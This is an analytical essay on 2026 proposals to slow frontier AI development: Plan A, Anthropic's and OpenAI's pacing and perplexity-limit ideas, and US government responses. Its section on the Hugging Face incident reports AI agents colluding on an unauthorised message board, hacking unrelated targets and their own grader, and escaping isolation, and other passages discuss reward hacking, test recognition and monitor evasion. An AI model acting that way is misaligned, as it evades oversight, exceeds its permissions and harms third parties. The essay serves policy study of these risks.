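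Under the second option, the government would measure capabilities on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and change the required shares if AI was advancing too quickly. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. Auditors would then not have to decide whether an experiment is really about safety, because a company that used the share to improve its products would be giving the improvements to its competitors. If both figures are shares of a company's total computing power, only 5% would remain for private research and training. Kokotajlo estimates that companies now use about half for these. In the interview he suggested a milder limit of 20%, which he guessed would slow progress by a quarter to a half.

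The nine-month rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If a company needs three months to build a new model with the help of the last one, it could produce four generations in a year, each speeding up the next. If it had to wait nine months before using each model for research, every generation would take a year. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The rule also gives people more time to discover that a model is untrustworthy before it helps build its successor.

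The AI Futures Project considers the risk threshold the best option if the government can run it well. A company with a strong safety case could continue at full speed, and rivals would have a reason to agree on safer but less efficient methods. But assessors would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the system.

The example limit of 1% a month is also extremely permissive. Over a year it adds up to about 11%, roughly 11 million times the limit Stuart Russell proposed. Kokotajlo puts the total risk of catastrophe under the whole of Plan A at about 15%, and AI development at the monthly limit would reach that total in 16 months. The 1% figure makes sense only as an emergency ceiling for a very dangerous period, and the government would have to lower it quickly.

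### Whether slowing at home lets China win

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow it in China, in response to the objection that Chinese companies would carry on while American ones waited. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they could also steal algorithms and whole models. If American models were weaker, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

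Kokotajlo goes further and thinks slowing American companies may be the most effective way to slow Chinese ones. He admits that China would catch up a little and that he hasn't worked out the idea in detail. He also assumes, without public evidence, that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated every American AI company.

The strength of this reply depends on how fast Chinese companies could advance without copying. Suppose the best of them is six months behind, and American companies slow to half their present speed. If the Chinese company could manage only half the present American speed on its own, it would never close the gap. At 80%, it would catch up in 20 months. If American companies paused completely, it would catch up in 12 months at half speed and in seven and a half at 80%. The reply is therefore a much better defence of pacing than of a long pause. Copying can only bring a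 follower up to the leader's level, so we can infer little from it about what China would do after catching up.

*AI 2040* puts the agreement with China first, but Kokotajlo now wishes it had started with American regulation. He thinks Chinese officials would take the United States more seriously if it had already made some sacrifices. Timing is another reason, because the deal in the scenario comes only in 2029 and his median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

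But slowing American companies first could also make China less willing to sign a treaty. Kokotajlo expects Chinese leaders to want a deal if they realise they are losing, and the authors accept that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. A president who slowed American companies would need to open talks while those companies were still clearly ahead.

Plan A carries a greater risk of strengthening China than the domestic rules do. Davidson points out that it makes American algorithms public and gives China a larger share of the world's computing power. By 2040, the American share falls from 80% to 35%, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. If the agreement then failed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

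### How much risk the authors think time removes

Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions. If that means a risk of at least 50%, the 15% risk under Plan A is at least 35 percentage points lower. He compares the remaining risk to Russian roulette, and says different members of the group would give different numbers.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had earlier published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranks five plans by how much political will they need. Its plan letters don't correspond exactly to those in *AI 2040*.

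| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained | What the time pays for | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through a strong agreement | 10 years | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled rise in capability | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Focused safety research | In between |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and perhaps makeshift hand-over to AIs | In between |
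| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Whatever safety work the team can do with limited computing power | In between |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little | Almost nothing | 75% |

A hand-over means trusting AI systems to continue the safety work themselves. In Plan C, people have only a few months to decide whether those systems are trustworthy. A decade would let people test the systems, find faults and start again if necessary.

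Greenblatt's best and worst cases differ by 68 percentage points, but ten years of delay alone would not remove all of that risk. Governments that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend more on safety and supervise companies more closely. If a chip shortage forced indifferent companies to wait ten years, the benefit would be much smaller.

### What the estimates rest on

These figures are judgements that depend mainly on the starting risk and how fast research reduces it. Under Bostrom's model, lowering the risk from 50% to 15% in ten years requires research to cut the remaining risk by about 11% a year. Lowering it from 75% to 7% requires 21% a year. If research managed only 2% a year, a 50% risk would still be 41% after ten years. Nobody has measured the true rate, and a single breakthrough or failure could change it.

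The war games are weak evidence for the estimates. About ten of them began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and these ended much better on average than the others. But the person playing the AIs often decided whether the AIs were trustworthy, so the games are little help in judging how hard the technical problem is. They are better evidence of how officials might behave under pressure, although the players weren't facing real voters or enemies. The day after the scenario was published, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and called for equally detailed scenarios of competing plans.

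Other forecasters start from lower estimates of the risk. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, an earlier talk, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and still called that terrible. For someone with that estimate, a plan that left a 15% risk would barely help, though they would probably expect Plan A to leave less risk than Kokotajlo expects.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median estimates of catastrophe by 2100 differed by only eight percentage points between rapid and slow AI progress. Even a slowdown that removed all eight points would lower the risk by less than a quarter as much as Kokotajlo's figures imply. Carlsmith's calculation suggests that a ten-year delay must lower the risk by at least one to ten points to be worthwhile, depending on the version of the calculation. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's figures easily exceed that threshold, while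 the panel's would meet it only in the less demanding versions. The institute's sceptics put the total risk far below one point, so by their estimates even a ten-year delay that eliminated the risk would not be worthwhile.

### What happens if the deal collapses

Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that it could make a later race far more dangerous, because it limits software progress but lets countries keep building data centres. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

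The plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy. America would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's with little loss of life. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the rival country. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose the computing power they had gained since it began.

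Davidson doubts that a government would actually destroy a cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each country knows that an attack would bring retaliation. In Plan A, fear of retaliation would discourage the victim of cheating from acting, because it would lose its own data centres too. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. If it hesitated for a few days, the cheat might win.

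Whether this makes Plan A a bad bet depends on how dangerous the present race is. As an invented example, suppose the race carries a 60% risk of disaster, and a deal would reduce that to 5% if it held but raise it to 90% if it collapsed. The deal then lowers the overall risk if it has more than a 35% chance of holding. If the race instead carries a 10% risk, and the deal would change that to 2% if it held and 40% if it collapsed, it would need at least a 79% chance of holding. Someone who expects disaster can therefore reasonably accept an unstable treaty that a more optimistic person should reject.

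Davidson would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If the agreement then collapsed, companies would need time to build more computers before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo thinks this is reasonable but has two reservations. The first is that governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. The second is that extra computing power would let developers choose safer, less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable English.

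### What safety researchers would do with the time

A delay reduces the risk only if people use it well. Kokotajlo's first example is ordinary work that companies neglect when they race. Some training exercises are impossible to complete honestly, so a model can earn the reward only by cheating, and it learns to cheat. With more time, developers could find and remove those exercises. They could also keep models that write out their reasoning in words, even if a design that reasoned in a private code were five times more efficient, and retrain a model from scratch if its design turned out to be unsafe.

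Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of purely human research would be enough. He places his hopes in a huge workforce of expert-level AIs, which would have to be honest before people could rely on their findings. Keeping AI at today's level for ten years might therefore achieve much less than he expects from Plan A. In one war game, governments limited the computing power for AI development but didn't require companies to publish their research. Few people could work with the AIs, and safety research made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened in about two of the games.

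*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* criticizes the scenario for offering too little incentive for the safety research its success depends on. The AI Futures Project has published a research plan, but *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* repeats the group's warning that it is "a very rough draft". The group wrote the plan for a single responsible company with only a short lead, so it doesn't explain how several governments should use a decade. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one author accepts that making AIs good enough at philosophy to take over the remaining problems may be very difficult, and wishes the group had thought about this more carefully.

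## Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project wrote its rules for a government to impose. Since 2023, some frontier developers have promised to stop on their own under certain conditions, and in 2026 leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on the whole industry. These companies know more than any government about what their systems can do, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the details.

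### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and tell the other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to run the scheme: public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, and law.

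Such pauses could be frequent. If five developers each test four models a year, and every model has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 64% chance of at least one pause each year. Each company would lose time whenever a rival's model failed, so all would have a reason to prefer easy tests.

Companies adopted the parts of the idea that needed no coordination. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Others published frameworks listing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every rival would have scored only 52%. Hardly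 any company said which capabilities would make it pause development, or put a number on the risk it would accept. The scores are for written policies, so a careful company with a vague document could score badly.

Some of the promises now depend on what rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of other companies, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It still promised to delay development if it had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking, and for "Critical" capability it also requires them during development. But OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Each company's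 leadership decides whether the company has met its own conditions.

### Anthropic's June statement and the staff letter

In June 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. Quartz reported that they wanted companies and governments to create a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions.

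Under these proposals, companies would slow down only if their competitors agreed to do the same, and no accident or test result would be enough without that agreement. Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of the countries in the earlier example of a race, which would stop only if they were confident that their rivals would stop too. The weakness is that every company can sincerely make this offer while all of them carry on. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI would complicate monitoring, although the largest data centres are also the easiest for inspectors to find.

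In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter on pacing that prompted the AI Futures Project's domestic proposals. MIRI's draft treaty estimated that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, though some signatories may not be researchers. The signatories' request for government help is close to Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes. They are harder to accuse of exaggerating the danger for profit than their employers are, because many AI employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

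### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The incident that most changed the debate involved OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose ranking of safety plans appeared in the previous section.

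METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes thousands of agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages. The two outlets may have counted different groups, such as the agents that took part in the attack and all those that used the board.

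The agents were trying to do well on a test, a more modest aim than seizing power, but they attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the system that graded them. This is a problem for safety cases that multiply the failure rates of several barriers. A developer might calculate that one agent has a tiny chance of getting past its monitors, but that calculation is of little use if hundreds of agents can share what they learn and act together.

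Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and one company's poor security might explain much of what happened. But similar, less severe incidents have happened at other developers, including Anthropic. Axios reports that companies can no longer guarantee, with current systems, that agents won't escape their testing environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

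Six days was enough to establish what the agents did, but explaining why they did it takes longer. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete records and interview staff. They would also search the training data for earlier incidents and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Without this work, a company could fix the particular weakness its agents had used without changing their tendency to exploit weaknesses.

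### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the incident as one of two reasons for wanting AI to advance more slowly. The other was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by building a persistent network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

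Amodei thought pausing in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models show these behaviours, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

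How much risk two years of safety research would remove depends on how fast the research moves. If it cut the remaining risk by 10% a year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, two years would remove only 19%, but if it halved the risk every year, two years would remove 75%. Amodei is therefore counting on a rate closer to the second. His argument about studying capable models is a reason to expect that, but nobody has measured how fast research reduces the risk.

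His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
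3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue throughout. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. This gives the plan an independently checked condition for proceeding, but "adequate" could mean a week or a year. The steps also differ greatly in difficulty. Any company could admit evaluators immediately, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever its rivals did. The third step would require cooperation from China, and Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to that country. Those restrictions might give the US government bargaining power, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to distrust an offer to slow down together.

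### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees received equipment, office space and access to Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

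Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since criminals or competitors could use some of it. Evaluators can see the secret material and tell the public what they conclude. The first large test of this arrangement came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

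METR had secured the right to tell readers about these redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. That protection is useful, but a government, like any other reader, still has to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen it, were significantly uncertain. A rule that depended on knowing how fast AI was accelerating research would therefore be hard to apply even with complete access.

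A month before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that accountants' independence standards would probably disqualify METR. He also thought METR had too few people, and that any authority it had at Anthropic would last only as long as the company allowed.

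The evaluators' lack of authority is the most serious problem for pacing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by law. METR can publish criticism, and it could embarrass Anthropic by leaving and explaining why, but it can't stop a training run. A law could give evaluators that power, along with public funding and rules on conflicts of interest.

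### The November principles and the speed limit

In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three would require companies to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two are pacing and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Requiring evaluators by law would answer part of Gyges's objection, because a company could no longer send them away.

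The word "full" in the speed limit is important. As a simplified example, suppose building a better model takes 100 days of work, all of it in sequence. If AI can do half of that work almost instantly, the project takes 50 days. At 90% it takes ten days, and at 99% it takes one. Once AI does everything, people no longer limit the speed. Requiring people to do or review a tenth of the original work would keep progress to at most ten times its old rate, however fast the AI became. Experiments also need time on chips, so the real increase would be smaller.

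Unlike a ceiling on capability, a speed limit of this kind wouldn't require officials to know which ability would be dangerous. They would need to know how much of the research people still did and whether their reviews were real, since an engineer could technically comply by approving a thousand changes a day without reading them. The AI Futures Project's nine-month delay before a company may use a new model for research is easier to check, because auditors mainly need a date and a record of how the company uses the model.

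*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports and argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

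Anthropic says it has taken several voluntary steps towards the five principles and hopes to formalise them. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks careful developers can build it safely.

### OpenAI's common limits

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different way to decide when companies should slow down. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would then agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

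Language models begin their training, in a stage called pretraining, by learning to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A developer can then give a model text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss", and lower is better. Here are two invented models reading the same three tokens:

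| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability given to the second token | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability given to the third token | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

The weaker model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens, and the stronger model's to a choice between two.

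Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this process of learning to predict, and that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly when developers get better at it. If so, measuring perplexity could give warning of dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, whether people or AI systems made the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than limits on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. The same trend steadily weakens the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. Companies can also measure perplexity straight after pretraining, before they teach the model to write code or work as an agent.

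OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to cross that range at the earlier rate but would take less than seven weeks at the recent rate, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit after the first worrying result.

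Pachocki's example of a milestone that would let companies cross a limit is a successor to one of today's methods for monitoring models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of deception or cheating. Pachocki expects this method to become less reliable and models to get better at recognising tests.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, made the broader political case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are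 no limits. That is a little harsh, since the AI Futures Project's Plan A also has a ceiling that rises. But Plan A makes national regulators responsible for raising it, while Altman and Brockman call their ideas a starting point for shared standards.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks, and they can let it reason for longer. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity in OpenAI's own figures, although the company released them almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages.

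Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how far models could advance under a perplexity limit. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3. This suggests that a perplexity limit would slow progress by about half at most, with progress plausibly continuing at 35% to 75% of its current speed. The effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models, and adds that halving the speed might be about right.

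Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models harder to compare. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity per token is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity per token is 2, even though its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. Three OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. They seem right about the adjustment, since Ivanov made one for models from several developers.

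Deliberate cheating is a greater problem. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. A real company would do something subtler, such as making its model slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity easy to manipulate for this reason. Davidmanheim thinks most plausible alternatives would be even easier to manipulate, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. Embedded evaluators could help by choosing the test text themselves and keeping it secret.

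Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the sudden change in OpenAI's trend is an artefact of the measurement. The test text was computer code, which recent models have seen more of in training, and OpenAI admits that the test used only a small amount of it. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which makes the choice of code less worrying, but he didn't test OpenAI's models.

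Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite ban on superintelligence, made the most serious objection when he remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A company can tell that its next model will predict better without knowing whether it will be able to design a pathogen. Any limit would therefore be a guess about danger, like the limits on training computation in the EU's rules or the draft treaty, though probably a better informed one.

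Pachocki did not name the value at which companies should stop or say who would enforce it, and each company would measure its own models unless someone else had access to them. He also did not say how good "a successor" to today's monitors must be, so it could be anything from a modest improvement to a method that works on superintelligence. Companies could set that standard with a test. For example, outside experts could secretly plant examples of dangerous behaviour and require the monitor to catch at least 99% of them. By the earlier arithmetic for testing failure rates, showing this would take about 300 planted examples without a miss, provided the model couldn't tell them from real situations.

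Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it's safe to resume. He would rather limit computing power for AI research, or delay the use of new models, than forbid models above some level of capability. Under a capability limit, companies would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited, and a rival who stole those discoveries could end the arrangement.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own perplexity figures, and on 4 December it did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shares the company's pretraining curve, which also falls over time, and welcomes work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it that a complete pacing regime would have to mitigate. The two competitors had revealed data that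 AI companies rarely share, within two weeks of each other and without a law requiring it, though they had not agreed on a limit.

### Self-interest and antitrust

A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leaders. Amodei presents coordinated pacing partly as a way for developers to do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when it made its June statement, and warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to build its own successor can help promote it.

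Some of the companies' behaviour, such as asking to remain liable in court and inviting states to pass stricter laws, is hard to explain if they only want to keep out competitors. OpenAI also gave rivals a clearer view of its progress by publishing its perplexity figures, which Mowshowitz thinks was a real sacrifice. The companies' self-interest is still a good reason to let outsiders check their claims. Anthropic's redactions are hard to defend because they limit such checks, even if every one protects a genuine secret.

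Amodei also defends Anthropic more broadly by arguing that it can start a "race to the top", in which others copy a responsible company's safety practices because it attracts the best staff and customers. He says that competitors became more interested in particular practices after candidates cited them as reasons for choosing Anthropic. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Copying those practices would help much more if they could contain a dangerous system.

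American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to coordinate by themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can be illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected public safety as a defence. Frontier developers that agreed to delay their models could face a similar case.

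There are ways around the antitrust problem. Kaplan describes Pachocki's scheme as one that companies could adopt individually. Separate promises are probably safer in court than a contract, though they are easier to abandon. Companies could also agree only on methods of measurement, or Congress could either require the limits or exempt them from antitrust law. Although the legal difficulty gives companies a respectable excuse to wait, it is a weak argument against limits and a good reason to involve the government.

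### Whether the measures match the danger

If Amodei's September forecast was right, a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage between March and September 2027. The evaluators he has let in can report problems but not prevent them, and the limits he proposes for the industry depend on laws that Congress hasn't passed. Someone who believed the forecast might expect him to stop training more capable models until those protections existed. Davidmanheim wants every company to stop until they agree on rules.

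Amodei would answer that if Anthropic stopped alone, other companies would continue, so the danger would remain and Anthropic would lose its influence over how they behaved. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral halt but a weaker one against a short delay, because a company that released a model two months later to fix a known problem would still be in the industry. Amodei also has personal reasons to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

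He does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This promise is stronger than the June offer, which depended on other companies, but the evidence would have to convince the leaders of a company whose business is building AI. A government that wanted to rely on the promise would need to specify in writing what evidence would trigger it and have someone else judge that evidence.

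## How governments responded in 2026

Most frontier developers are American, so requests to slow AI development went mainly to the US government. By early December 2026 it had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of one model, obtained voluntary promises from six companies, and reportedly asked two of them to pause one kind of research. It had not set a limit on how fast AI capabilities may advance.

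### The June order and GPT-5.6

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), after postponing it the month before. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final text allows up to 30 days.

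The order is mostly about defending computer systems. Trump gave officials 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may choose to let the government use them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, and to work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let defenders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

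Koessler and her co-authors recommended roughly this kind of capability threshold, but the order doesn't require a company to do anything when its model crosses the threshold. Trump also ruled out using these provisions to require licensing or approval of new models. He attributed America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The government kept the resulting framework confidential. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and allies ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones, and that officials could use the process to deny the public access to a model. Keeping the hacking tests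 secret makes sense, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials had good grounds for holding a model back.

On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request grew out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, and reflected concern about how the model could be misused.

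A staggered release gives defenders time to fix their systems before hackers get the model. It does little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, because OpenAI could still run GPT-5.6 internally and use it to help build a successor.

The request was legally voluntary, but a company that wants the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate proposal for compulsory licensing as effectively a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

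In an essay responding to the June order, Dario Amodei called for the law to go further, with mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Within six months, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

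### Congress after the summer's incidents

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave lawmakers a specific event to respond to. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI shutdowns (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

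Such a switch would be useful if a model misbehaved in its developer's own data centre, but it would not stop the swarm Amodei fears, which would run on hijacked computers all over the world. Officials would have to order the shutdown before the agents escaped, when they would have the least evidence that the agents were dangerous.

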